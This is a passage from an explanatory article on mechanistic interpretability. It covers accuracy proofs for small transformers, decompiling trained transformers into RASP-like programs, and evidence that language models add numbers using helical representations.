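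The head attends more to larger numbers. Raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by 1.236 on average, which multiplies its weight by $e^{1.236}$, or about 3.44. In the list 12, 40, 37, 5, the 40 therefore gets about 41 times as much weight as the 37, and almost 98% of the total. The head then copies the number it attends to by raising that number's output score. The order of the list has little effect.

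The hardest lists have several numbers just below the maximum. In the list 39, 40, 39, 39, the 40 gets only about 53% of the attention. Copying is also unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only in the 2,401 lists where all four numbers are that small.

### From every list to a shorter proof

The first shortcut is to check only lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. An attention head outputs a weighted average, so a mixture of wrong numbers can't cause a larger error than the worst of them would alone. Gross and colleagues prove a version of this rule. To cover the list 12, 40, 37, 5, it's enough to check simpler lists such as 40, 37, 37, 5 and 40, 12, 12, 5. They also assume the worst order for each list. This leaves at most 64³ combinations of three numbers, or about 262,000, however long the list is.

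An even shorter proof uses only two numbers at a time, the largest and the last. Attention depends on a number's size, so numbers smaller than the maximum by at least some gap receive little of it. The calculation can therefore treat them as a group and assume the most harmful one. If another number falls inside the gap, the calculation counts the whole list as wrong. With a gap of 5 everywhere, this rule alone would count 23% of all lists as wrong.

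The table gives averages over the 151 networks, with operations rounded to a power of two.

| Proof strategy | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 95.3% |
| Check combinations of two numbers | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared variation | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 34.9% |
| Two numbers, with attention scores simplified to one pattern | 4.2 × 10⁶ | 67.5% |
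| The same, with errors bounded matrix by matrix | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 31.6% |

The correction in the fourth row deals with a common problem in worst-case reasoning. Suppose one part of the network contributes $y$ to a score and another contributes $-y$, where $y$ can be anything from −10 to 10. The sum is always 0, but taking the worst case of each part separately gives −20, because it uses a different $y$ for each. Gross and colleagues avoid this by moving the average of one part into the other before taking each part's worst case, which raises the proven accuracy from 35% to 70%.

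The last two rows use the finding that the attention score depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. If the table of scores for all 64 × 64 pairs of numbers is split into independent patterns, the strongest is about 620 times as strong as the next, so the calculation can use that pattern alone and add a limit on the resulting error. These steps save little computation in a network this small, but the computation they need grows more slowly with the size of the vocabulary.

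They tried 102 strategies: the first two in the table and 100 variants of the shorter proof. Proofs that used more understanding gave looser bounds because they were shorter and left out more detail. Among proofs of the same kind, the bound tended to be tighter for networks whose attention scores came closer to a single pattern. A loose bound may therefore come from a short proof, a poor explanation, or both.

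The advantage over running every input is much clearer for longer lists. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks on these, including some with 128 possible numbers instead of 64. The results for 64 numbers were:

| List length | Possible lists | Operations to run them all | Operations, three-number proof | Accuracy it proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 95.3% |
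| 5 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 6.7 × 10⁷ | 94.1% |
| 10 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁸ | 91.4% |
| 20 | 1.3 × 10³⁶ | 3.6 × 10⁴⁴ | 5.4 × 10⁸ | 88.4% |

Running every list of 20 numbers would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The proof takes less than two minutes.

### Proofs compared with random tests

Random testing is far easier and usually gives a better estimate of average accuracy. If a network answers 10,000 random lists correctly, its error rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. But it could still get about 5,000 lists of four numbers wrong, and these could all be of one kind, like the strings with a single b that the toy program in the first section got wrong.

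A proof covers whole groups of lists, and the network is right on every list in a covered group, even one picked by an adversary. Gross and colleagues can therefore bound accuracy for any distribution of valid lists, including ones unlike the training data. However, the three-number proof leaves about 790,000 lists of four numbers uncovered, although the network gets nearly all of them right.

Statistical guarantees can also cover much larger networks, even when nobody understands how those networks work. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives meaningful error bounds for language models adapted to make safety judgments, in one case from only 792 samples. The bounds depend on how much the changes made to the model during adaptation can be compressed. They were meaningless for a standard adaptation method whose changes took 0.8 to 28 million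 bits to describe. Such guarantees concern average error on inputs like those sampled, so they give little assurance about rare inputs.

Proofs like those of Gross and colleagues also need a precise definition of a right answer, which most uses of a language model lack. Someone has to work out the mechanism and write the theorem by hand. The theorems treat weights as exact real numbers, but computers round them, and Gross and colleagues left accounting for the rounding to future work.

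### Small errors that add up

The biggest obstacle Gross and colleagues report is structureless noise, their term for small parts of the weights that fit no known pattern. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. Each matrix is close to a simple pattern, and so is their product. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way, the estimated error in the product was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the resulting accuracy bound useless.

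By a rough calculation, worst-case error estimates become looser with each matrix multiplication. Each entry in a product of these matrices is a sum of 32 terms. If the terms have errors of equal size and random signs, the errors mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about √32, or 5.7, times a single error. An estimate based only on the sizes of the errors has to allow for a sum 32 times a single error. Multiplying four matrices takes three such steps, so the worst case is 32³ = 32,768 times a single error, while the typical size is about 181 times. The worst-case estimate is therefore about 181 times too large, and each further multiplication increases that factor by another 5.7 times.

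Multiplying the matrices out would give the true error, but the shorter proof was meant to avoid that work. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why random errors fail to build up across layers. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. Like test results, these estimates would lack the certainty of a proof.

Superposition raises a similar problem. In episode 40 of AXRP (2025), a podcast on AI safety research, Gross explained that checking how close random directions are to perpendicular means comparing them in pairs, and that a faster method would require solving open problems in computer science. The alternative is to choose the directions systematically, perhaps by rearranging the network so that it works by design rather than only on average. He said he hadn't yet found anything in theory that looked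 like a fundamental obstacle to larger proofs.

### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

The transformers that find the largest number have no MLP. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the MLP in networks that add modulo 59 by the Pizza method. Earlier researchers had run this MLP on every pair of inputs to establish what it computes, but they hadn't explained how its neurons compute it.

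Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an integral. With $w$ for a frequency's angle per step, as in the previous section, the integral is

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac23\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The right side is the score the network needs for answer $c$. Each neuron has its own phase $\phi$, and its output weights have a phase of almost exactly $2\phi$. Each neuron contributes the area of one rectangle under the curve. The phase determines the rectangle's position and height, and the size of the neuron's weights determines its width. With enough neurons at fairly even phases, the rectangles add up to nearly the full integral.

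This gives an upper bound on the error without trying any inputs. The relevant part of the curve never has a slope steeper than 2, so it can't move far from a rectangle's height within that rectangle's width. A single pass through the neurons gives a bound that holds for every $a$, $b$ and $c$. For the four frequencies in the main network, the bounds were 48% to 70% of the integral's average size. The actual errors, found by running every input, were 3% to 5%.

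The error limits are loose because Yip and colleagues couldn't account for cancellation between neighbouring regions with slightly too many and slightly too few rectangles without a lot of computation. The limits also apply only to the MLP's calculation, so they don't guarantee the accuracy of the whole network. In 100 of the 151 trained networks, every neuron had matching input and output frequencies. In those networks, the actual errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies, and the median limit for that group was 40%.

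The analysis also revealed part of the mechanism that the Pizza account had missed. The Pizza formula explained 86% of the variance in the main network's scores, but the Clock formula explained 98%, even though the network's attention was fixed. Most neurons have a weak second wave at twice their main frequency. This wave raises the right answer's score for inputs on opposite sides of the circle, where the Pizza mechanism is weak. A program written from the Pizza formula alone would be much less confident than the network on those inputs.

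### Failed proofs for group operations

Wu and colleagues used proofs to compare explanations of networks that combine permutations of five objects. From each explanation, they built an idealized network and calculated how far the right answer's score exceeds every wrong answer's score. They then calculated an upper bound on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones. If the right answer's lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must be right.

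In their own explanation, the network stores small sets of vectors that each permutation only rearranges. One such set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, which change places as the five objects do. A group of neurons covers all 25 pairs of these vectors. These pairs resemble the 25 coset checks that Stander and colleagues found, but the new explanation also specifies how large the weights are and how the neurons work together. The idealized network then treats all 14,400 inputs alike, so running it on one input is enough to establish its accuracy on all of them.

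Of 100 trained networks, the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 and guaranteed nothing for about half. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of those networks didn't fit their explanation. In some, neurons that should have shared a direction used different ones, and in others, some of the 25 pairs were missing. They found one or both problems in 45 networks. For the other 55, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input.

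The coset explanation gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for every network. It describes when a neuron's inputs cancel but not how large their sum is when they don't, so the proof has to use the worst case. Wu and colleagues caution that a useless bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, because turning the explanation into a proof may have introduced unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions.

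They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset explanation can't describe, and got results in the same direction as the original ones. Interventions can refute an explanation, but an incomplete one may still pass, so the successful predictions reported in the previous section are weaker support for cosets than they seemed.

### A language model with 33 million weights

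The largest network on which researchers have worked through this approach in detail appears to be TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model that writes simple children's stories. It has about 4,000 times as many weights as the transformers that find the largest number. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to avoid writing each proof by hand. It starts from a crosscoder, a second network trained to represent the first network's internal vectors at many layers using one set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

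The proof follows the error in this description from layer to layer:

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+\delta_l$$

Here $\varepsilon_l$ is the largest possible error at layer $l$, $K_l$ is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference, and $\delta_l$ is the new error the layer adds. If every layer could triple a difference, an early error could be 81 times as large after four layers.

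Much of the new error arises because several features reach an MLP neuron together, and the neuron's cut-off at zero makes it impossible to treat them separately. The simplest proof keeps only the strongest feature at each neuron, which accounts for 30% of the total feature input in an ordinary crosscoder. Penalizing the other features during training raised this share to 80% but also increased the crosscoder's reconstruction error by about 20%. The trade-off was similar across Pythia language models spanning three orders of magnitude in size.

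The bounds were meaningful within a single MLP layer but useless for the whole model. The researchers have a complete error formula for MLP layers, a first version for attention, and none yet for layer normalization. They don't expect the current procedure to give meaningful bounds for a complete model.

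## Decompiling ordinary trained transformers into RASP

The proofs in the previous section start from mechanisms that people worked out by hand. Michaud, Liao and colleagues automated that work for recurrent networks in *Opening the AI black box* (2024). Their method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), trains a network on examples of a task and converts the trained network into Python code. Huang and colleagues have since built a method for ordinary transformers, trained without the restrictions that Transformer Programs need.

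### Python from recurrent networks

A recurrent network keeps a hidden state $h$, a vector that it updates with each new input $x$ and uses to produce an output $y$:

$$h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad y_i = g(h_i)$$

In MIPS, $f$ and $g$ are small MLPs. The method first searches for the smallest network that solves the task perfectly on a large test batch. Many sets of weights give the same outputs, because one can transform the hidden state and adjust the weights to match. MIPS then looks for a simple set and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

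In the third step, MIPS looks for discrete values in the hidden states. Suppose a state with one dimension takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. These equal 0.2 plus 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5, so the state probably stores a whole number. In other networks, the states form clusters that stand for combinations of bits. MIPS can then write $f$ and $g$ as lookup tables, and in the last step it searches for short formulas that reproduce the tables.

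For adding two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, or two bits. MIPS extracted these updates for each new pair of digits, `c` and `d`:

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b + c + d > 1
```

The symbol `^` gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The variable `a` is the output digit and `b` is the carry, so this is the method children learn for adding in columns. Michaud and colleagues also used a verification tool to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly.

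MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks, which were limited to those the recurrent networks had learned perfectly. GPT-4 Turbo, which had three attempts to infer each program from examples, solved 30. MIPS alone solved 13 tasks, and GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11. The version of GPT-4 Turbo tested dates from January 2024, so the comparison doesn't show how current language models would do.

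Some extractions failed because noise put a few wrong numbers in the lookup tables, so no short formula fit them. Others failed because the network stored continuous quantities instead of whole numbers. This happened when the task was to find the most frequent number in a list, which is one of the easiest tasks to decompile from a transformer.

### Short programs and longer inputs

Transformers trained on short inputs often fail on longer ones. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed a way to predict when they will succeed, using RASP-L, a version of RASP restricted to operations that transformers learn easily. They conjectured that a transformer will generalize to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length.

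Xinting Huang and another group of co-authors developed a more formal version in 2025 with C-RASP, a dialect whose programs produce only counts and true-or-false values. A C-RASP program counts the positions so far that meet some condition, multiplies the counts by fixed whole numbers, and checks whether the total is at least zero:

$$\sum_k \lambda_k \cdot \#[\,j \le i\,]\,P_k(j) \;\ge\; 0$$

Here $\#[\,j \le i\,]\,P_k(j)$ is the number of positions up to $i$ where condition $P_k$ holds. With $\lambda = 1$ for the letter a and $\lambda = -1$ for the letter b, the test checks whether a has occurred at least as often as b. The test is the same for every input length.

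The conjecture is about which tasks transformers generalize on. Even if its predictions are right, a transformer might generalize by a method other than the short program. Huang and colleagues wanted to find out whether trained transformers contain such programs.

### Rewriting the weights as D-RASP

The target language is D-RASP, short for Decompiled RASP. Its programs start from two variables, `token` and `pos`, which have a 1 in the slot for the current token or position and 0 in the other slots. D-RASP keeps RASP's `select`, `aggregate` and elementwise operations and adds `project`, which turns a variable into scores for the next token. The main difference from RASP is that `select` can give any score to a pair of positions, and `aggregate` applies a softmax to those scores, as a real attention head does.

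The translation relies on multiplying out the attention scores. At the input, the residual stream at position $i$ is $E\,t_i + P\,p_i$, where $t_i$ and $p_i$ are the values of `token` and `pos`, and $E$ and $P$ are the embedding matrices. With query and key matrices $Q$ and $K$, a head in the first layer scores positions $i$ and $s$ by

$$(E t_i + P p_i)^{\top} Q^{\top} K\, (E t_s + P p_s)$$

This expands into four terms, one for each pairing of tokens and positions. The first is $t_i^{\top}(E^{\top}Q^{\top}K E)\,t_s$, and the matrix in brackets has one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary. Each entry is the score for one pair of tokens, so a person can read it directly. The matrix is no longer indexed by the dimensions of the residual stream, which have no labels, so rotating the stream and adjusting the weights to match would leave it unchanged.

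The same multiplication works in later layers only if layer normalization is linear, so its division is replaced by a constant, fitted separately for each use. Huang and colleagues cite Baroni and colleagues (2025), who found that language models can be fine-tuned to run this way with little loss. But fine-tuning changes the model, so a program extracted afterwards would describe the changed version.

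Besides one variable for every path through the layers, the translated program needs a `select` line in every head for every pair of variables. When the method also splits each MLP into one operation per input variable, a transformer with four heads per layer ends up with ten times as many variables after each layer. The line counts for a four-layer network are as follows:

| Layer | Variables going in | `select` lines | `aggregate` lines | Elementwise lines | Variables coming out |
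|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,600 | 80 | 100 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 160,000 | 800 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 16,000,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

With 20,000 `project` lines and two more for the output, the total is 16,201,616 lines. Each extra layer multiplies the total by about 100. For the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers of 12 heads each, the same formula gives about 6 × 10³² lines.

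### Finding the lines that matter

Nobody could write out such a program and then shorten it, so Huang and colleagues delete large groups of lines before expanding the rest. They start with the connections between whole components, such as the one from a first-layer head to a second-layer MLP. Each connection gets a learned probability of staying in the program. When a connection is off, the receiving component gets a learned constant instead of its usual input, which therefore carries no information about the text. Training then minimizes

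$$D_{KL}(\text{original} \,\|\, \text{pruned}) + \lambda \times (\text{expected number of connections})$$

The first term measures how far the pruned network's output probabilities are from the original's, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each connection. The constants that replace the division in layer normalization are learned at the same time.

They then split the surviving connections into separate paths and prune again, and finally do the same for the pairs of variables that `select` compares. Repeating this with different values of $\lambda$ gives a range of programs, from long and accurate to short and less accurate. They choose the shortest one that matches the original network on at least 90% of inputs.

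The remaining program is short and full of learned matrices. The method tries to replace each matrix with one from a small library of named patterns, called primitives. The primitive `k==q`, for example, selects positions where the key equals the query, and `k==q-1` selects the position just before. Primitives for MLPs include one that puts a 1 at the largest entry of a vector and 0 elsewhere. If no primitive fits a matrix, the method pushes its entries towards zero and then towards whole numbers, and a person has to interpret the result.

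### The most frequent character

One task is to read a string of letters and output the most common one. Huang and colleagues decompiled a one-layer and a four-layer transformer trained on it, both with four heads per layer. The full translations had 56 and 16,201,616 lines. Both came down to the same three:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
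```

The list of selectors in the first line is empty, so every position gets equal weight and `a1` holds each token's share of the input so far. The string "b a b c" becomes six tokens, with a start marker before the letters and a separator after them. At the separator, `a1` is 2/6 for b and 1/6 for each other token.

The second line turns each letter's share into that letter's score, leaving out the markers. The third line turns the scores into probabilities, and b gets the highest probability. The network needs only averages for this, not whole-number counts.

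The program is practically certain of its prediction because the library's matrices are multiplied by 10,000, which gives b a score of about 3,333 and the other letters about 1,667. Even in a string of 150 letters, a letter that occurs once more than any other leads by about 66. Match accuracy compares only the top predictions, so a program can pass without reproducing the network's confidence.

The program for the one-layer network solved the task on 100% of test strings, rounded to the nearest percent, and matched the network on 99%. The network made mistakes on 1.6% of strings with 101 to 150 letters, so simplifying the program seems to have removed a few of the network's errors.

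### Copying a string without repeats

A second task is to copy a sequence in which no token occurs twice. The extracted program for a two-layer transformer with one head per layer is, in slightly simplified notation:

```
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q), special_op=(k==BOS))
a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
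logits2 = project(op=(out==EOS))
prediction = softmax(logits1 + logits2)
```

BOS is the start marker and EOS the end marker. Lines 1 and 2 store the previous token at every position. Line 3 looks for a position whose stored token equals the current token. At the separator, it looks for a stored start marker instead, which starts the copy. Line 4 fetches the token at that position, and line 5 passes it to the output. Line 6 gives the end marker a constant advantage, which matters only when line 5 passes no token.

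The table traces the program on the input 7, 3, 9. The start marker is at position 0.

| Position | Token | Stored by line 2 | Position found by line 3 | Fetched by line 4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | start marker | | | |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | | | |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | | | |
| 4 | separator | 9 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 7 | separator | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 7 | 9 | 3 | 4 | separator | end marker |

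At position 7, the program finds the 9 stored at the separator. The separator isn't an ordinary token, so line 5 adds nothing useful and the end marker scores highest.

This is the induction head that Friedman and colleagues found in one of their Transformer Programs, but here it was extracted automatically from a standard transformer. The task forbids repeats because if 3 occurred twice in the input, line 3 would match two positions and line 4 would mix the tokens that followed each 3. Huang and colleagues also trained transformers to copy strings of only two symbols, where repeats are unavoidable. Even the best of those transformers copied no string of 101 to 150 symbols correctly.

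### Brackets and sorting

Some of the other programs explain why a network can handle longer inputs. One network read strings of opening and closing brackets, with at most four open at once, and had to say which symbols could come next. Its program averages over all tokens so far and then applies an MLP to the shares. Another opening bracket is allowed if

$$\#\text{open} - \#\text{close} < 4 \cdot \#\text{BOS}$$

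The input always contains exactly one start marker, so the marker's share of the input is 1 divided by the number of tokens. The network can use that share as a unit of measurement. After three opening brackets and one closing bracket, the difference between their shares is 2/5 and the limit is 4/5, so another bracket may open. After four opening brackets, the difference is 4/5, so no more may open. The difference and the limit are both divided by the number of tokens, so the rule works at any length the network's numerical precision can handle.

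The sorting program attends to input numbers larger than the one it has just written, favouring the smallest of them, and an MLP then picks the strongest candidate. When no larger number is left, attention spreads out and the MLP outputs the end marker. The RASP program that Weiss and colleagues wrote instead counts how many numbers are smaller than each one. A network that writes its answer one number at a time can use a simpler method.

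The sorting program has five lines, but its `select` operation uses a matrix with more than 22,000 entries to cover a vocabulary of 150 numbers, and its MLP is still a neural network because no primitive fitted it. Across all the published programs, primitives replaced 34% of `select` operations, 30% of `project` operations and 19% of MLPs. The rest are learned matrices or functions that people interpreted by looking at heat maps and sample inputs.

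An even more extreme case is a nine-line program for copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats. It combines three tokens into one variable, which has at least 16³ = 4,096 possible values, and compares pairs of these variables. The matrix for that comparison has about 16.8 million entries, although the whole network has fewer than two million weights. The matrix follows a rule simple enough to state in one sentence, but someone had to find that rule.

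### How many networks could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style transformers with one, two or four layers on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings defined by a rule, and the network has to output which symbols could legally come next. The researchers trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. During training, the position numbers started from random offsets, so the networks also learned embeddings for later positions.

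They counted a network as generalizing if it got at least 90% of inputs with 101 to 150 tokens entirely right. The table gives the number of tasks for which they could decompile the network that generalized best.

| | Best network generalized | Best network didn't generalize |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

The three algorithmic tasks in the right-hand column are binary addition, copying with repeats, and deciding whether the number of 1s is even.

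These figures describe the best case. For each task, Huang and colleagues tried many combinations of size, learning rate and dropout, and kept the network that did best on long inputs. That is a sensible way to find out whether transformers can learn short programs, but it can't tell us how often they do. A follow-up experiment gives a better idea. For each of the eight algorithmic tasks, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random seeds:

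| Task | Generalized | Decompiled | Different circuits | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| More 0s or 1s | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| The same for three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying, no repeated tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
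| Reversing, no repeated tokens | 8 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

The first row shows the advantage of a program over a circuit. The ten networks use seven different sets of components to find the most frequent letter, but all seven sets carry out the same program.

A decompiled program can also stop describing a network accurately as training continues. Huang and colleagues decompiled one network at two stages of training on the task of copying without repeated pairs. At step 3,300, the network matched the current and previous tokens separately and added the two scores. Later, its accuracy had hardly changed, but it used an MLP to combine three tokens first. The program from this later stage is the one with the 16.8-million-entry matrix.

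### Does a failure mean that there is no short program?

Huang and colleagues argue that networks that don't generalize probably rely on a tangle of heuristics, so there is no short program to extract. That would explain why decompilation fails on them, but the method may instead be missing programs that exist.

Several results favour their view. Even among networks of similar size trained on the same task, the ones that fail to generalize are the ones that can't be decompiled. At step 1,400 of training on copying without repeats, one network got 99.9% of short inputs right but only 81% of the longest ones, and it couldn't be decompiled. It could be decompiled after training finished, when it got 99% of the longest inputs right. When Huang and colleagues pruned the failed networks without simplifying layer normalization, most still needed a large share of their connections.

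But a short program will struggle to match a network that behaves erratically on long inputs, even if the network uses a simple method on short ones. To check this, the researchers took six networks that were almost perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but did badly on longer ones, and tried to match them on the short inputs alone. Three could then be decompiled, so these networks did contain short programs, although the programs don't describe their behavior at 150 tokens. For the other three, agreement stayed close to zero once layer normalization was made linear.

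The failures on the five formal languages are harder to explain by saying that the networks' computation is tangled. These networks got every test string right at every length, and the method still failed on them. One of them reads brackets nested at most three deep, and has one layer, one head and 16 dimensions. The networks for depths of two, four and twelve all gave readable programs, so it would be odd if depth three alone needed something complicated. The method failed at replacing layer normalization with a linear step.

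Normalization divides a vector by its spread, which takes one line in an ordinary programming language. A network that depends on this division may therefore have a short program that D-RASP can't express concisely. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss a short program when normalization isn't close to linear or when an MLP can't be split, but they consider this uncommon.

One of the five failures may have a different explanation. The language consists of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. C-RASP can't express this rule, so the conjecture predicts that transformers shouldn't fully generalize on it. The network's perfect score seems to contradict that, but Huang and colleagues point out that they didn't build a test set of especially hard strings, so the network may only appear to generalize.

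The experiment with random seeds also weakens the link between generalizing and decompiling. Two of the ten networks trained on interleaved strings could be decompiled, although none of the ten generalized. Three networks trained to copy strings without repeated pairs generalized but couldn't be decompiled. Counting the reversing task, at least six of the 80 networks don't fit the pattern.

I think the successes are much stronger evidence than the failures. When researchers get a three-line program by deleting everything else in a network, and that program predicts the network's answers, the network very likely works that way. When the method finds nothing, the network may still have a short program that the search missed or that D-RASP can't express. The networks in InterpBench would make a useful test because their programs are known in advance, so researchers could count how many the method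 misses.

### The 90% threshold

The threshold is stricter for tasks with long answers, because a match requires agreement at every scored position. If errors were independent, 90% agreement on whole 75-token answers would mean disagreement on only about one token in 700. For tasks with a one-token answer, such as finding the most frequent letter, the threshold allows up to one wrong prediction in ten.

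Some final programs also fall below 90%, because Huang and colleagues judge success after pruning, and replacing matrices with primitives can then lower the match further. The match fell from 92% to 80% for one program for interleaved strings, and from 94% to 86% for one for counting. For each task, another trained network gave a program that stayed above 90%, so these two drops don't affect the totals in the results table. The average match was 95% both before and after adding primitives.

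The match was measured on random inputs, so a program with a high score could still be wrong on every input of some rare kind.

### From small transformers to language models

Huang and colleagues chose GPT-2's position encoding, a learned vector for each position, because the theory of length generalization is best developed for it. Most current language models use other methods, and many use rotary encodings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. The score for two tokens then changes with the distance between them, so a single matrix in `select` no longer covers every pair of positions. Nobody knows yet how well the method would work on these models, though the obstacle may not be serious, since many of the extracted programs don't use `pos` at all.

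A large vocabulary is another difficulty, because the readable matrices have a row and a column for every token. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, each matrix would have about 2.5 billion entries, and primitives would have to replace far more of the matrices before a person could read the result.

Huang and colleagues don't expect a whole language model to turn into a simple RASP program. Its training data includes grammar, facts about the world and many kinds of tasks, and they see no reason a short program should cover them all. But they think it's plausible that language models contain short sub-programs for particular algorithmic tasks. Induction heads are the best evidence so far, because they do the same thing as the copying program above and researchers have found them in real language models.

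Testing that idea would mean choosing a task, collecting text in which the model performs it, and pruning every part of the model that doesn't affect the answers. The resulting program would describe the model only on such text. Arithmetic is an obvious first task because the right answers are known and researchers have already studied in some detail how language models add.

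## How language models add numbers

Language models learn to add while learning to predict text, without the restrictions or complete sets of sums that made small networks readable. In 2024, Tianyi Zhou and colleagues found that a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on arithmetic represented numbers partly as waves, as the modular-addition networks do. According to *Close enough?* (2026), which reviews this work, the model's MLPs used slow waves to approximate the size of an answer, and its attention layers used fast waves for modular arithmetic. Later studies looked for addition algorithms in general-purpose models.

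### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three open models with 6 to 8 billion weights: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Meta's Llama3.1-8B. They tested each model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, where every number and answer is a single token. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

They first ran GPT-J on the numbers 0 to 360 and applied a Fourier transform to the residual stream after the first layer. Waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers stood out. For numbers below 100, the stream also changed roughly in a straight line as the number grew. They combined both patterns in one formula:

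$$\text{helix}(a) = C\,\big[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\,\big]^{\top}$$

The matrix $C$, fitted to the model, maps these nine quantities into the residual stream. With a single wave, the formula traces a helix, because the point circles while it moves along the line. They included the period 100 partly because people write numbers in base ten.

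Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, as in the Clock algorithm from the toy networks. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It ends in 95 |

The numbers 95 and 195 have the same angles on all four circles, but the straight-line part can separate them.

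Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by running it on a sum and replacing the vector at the first number with a vector for a different number. They measured how much this raised the score of the new correct answer. The table gives the average rise at the layer where each replacement worked best.

| Replacement vector | Rise in score |
|---|---|
| The model's own vector for the new number | 8.34 |
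| Helix | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine directions in which the vectors vary most | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix therefore carries about 86% of the effect of the full vector. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula isn't so flexible that it would fit any data. But on three other tasks, including whole-number division, the helix did worse than the nine directions of greatest variation. The models' representations of numbers probably contain structure that the formula misses.

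### From two helices to their sum

In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix of the sum, and later MLPs turn it into scores for the possible answers. Twenty of the model's 448 heads account for 84% of the effect of all the heads, and 11 of its 28 MLPs account for 95% of the effect of all the MLPs.

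Kantamneni and Tegmark also examined individual neurons. GPT-J still completed 80% of prompts when they kept 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total, and fixed the rest at their average values. They described the input to each of these neurons as a combination of straight lines and waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. When they replaced the real inputs with these formulas, the neurons kept about 75% of their performance.

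Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find out how the MLPs turn two helices into the helix of the sum, or isolate the multiplication that the Clock requires, so the evidence for the Clock is incomplete. A helix of the sum at the last position shows how the model stores the answer, but another method could produce the same helix. In toy networks, the Pizza algorithm also ends in waves of $a+b$. The evidence is weaker still for Llama, where the helix of the sum explained less of the model's behaviour. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama uses additional algorithms, perhaps because its MLPs can multiply two readings of the residual stream.

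A plausible reason for a model to use circles is that they make addition less sensitive to small errors. A straight line fitted GPT-J's representations of the numbers almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.997. Yet adding numbers along that line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, where GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. Neighbouring numbers are so close together on the line that small errors change the answer, but they are far apart on the shorter circles.

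### Neurons as rules of thumb

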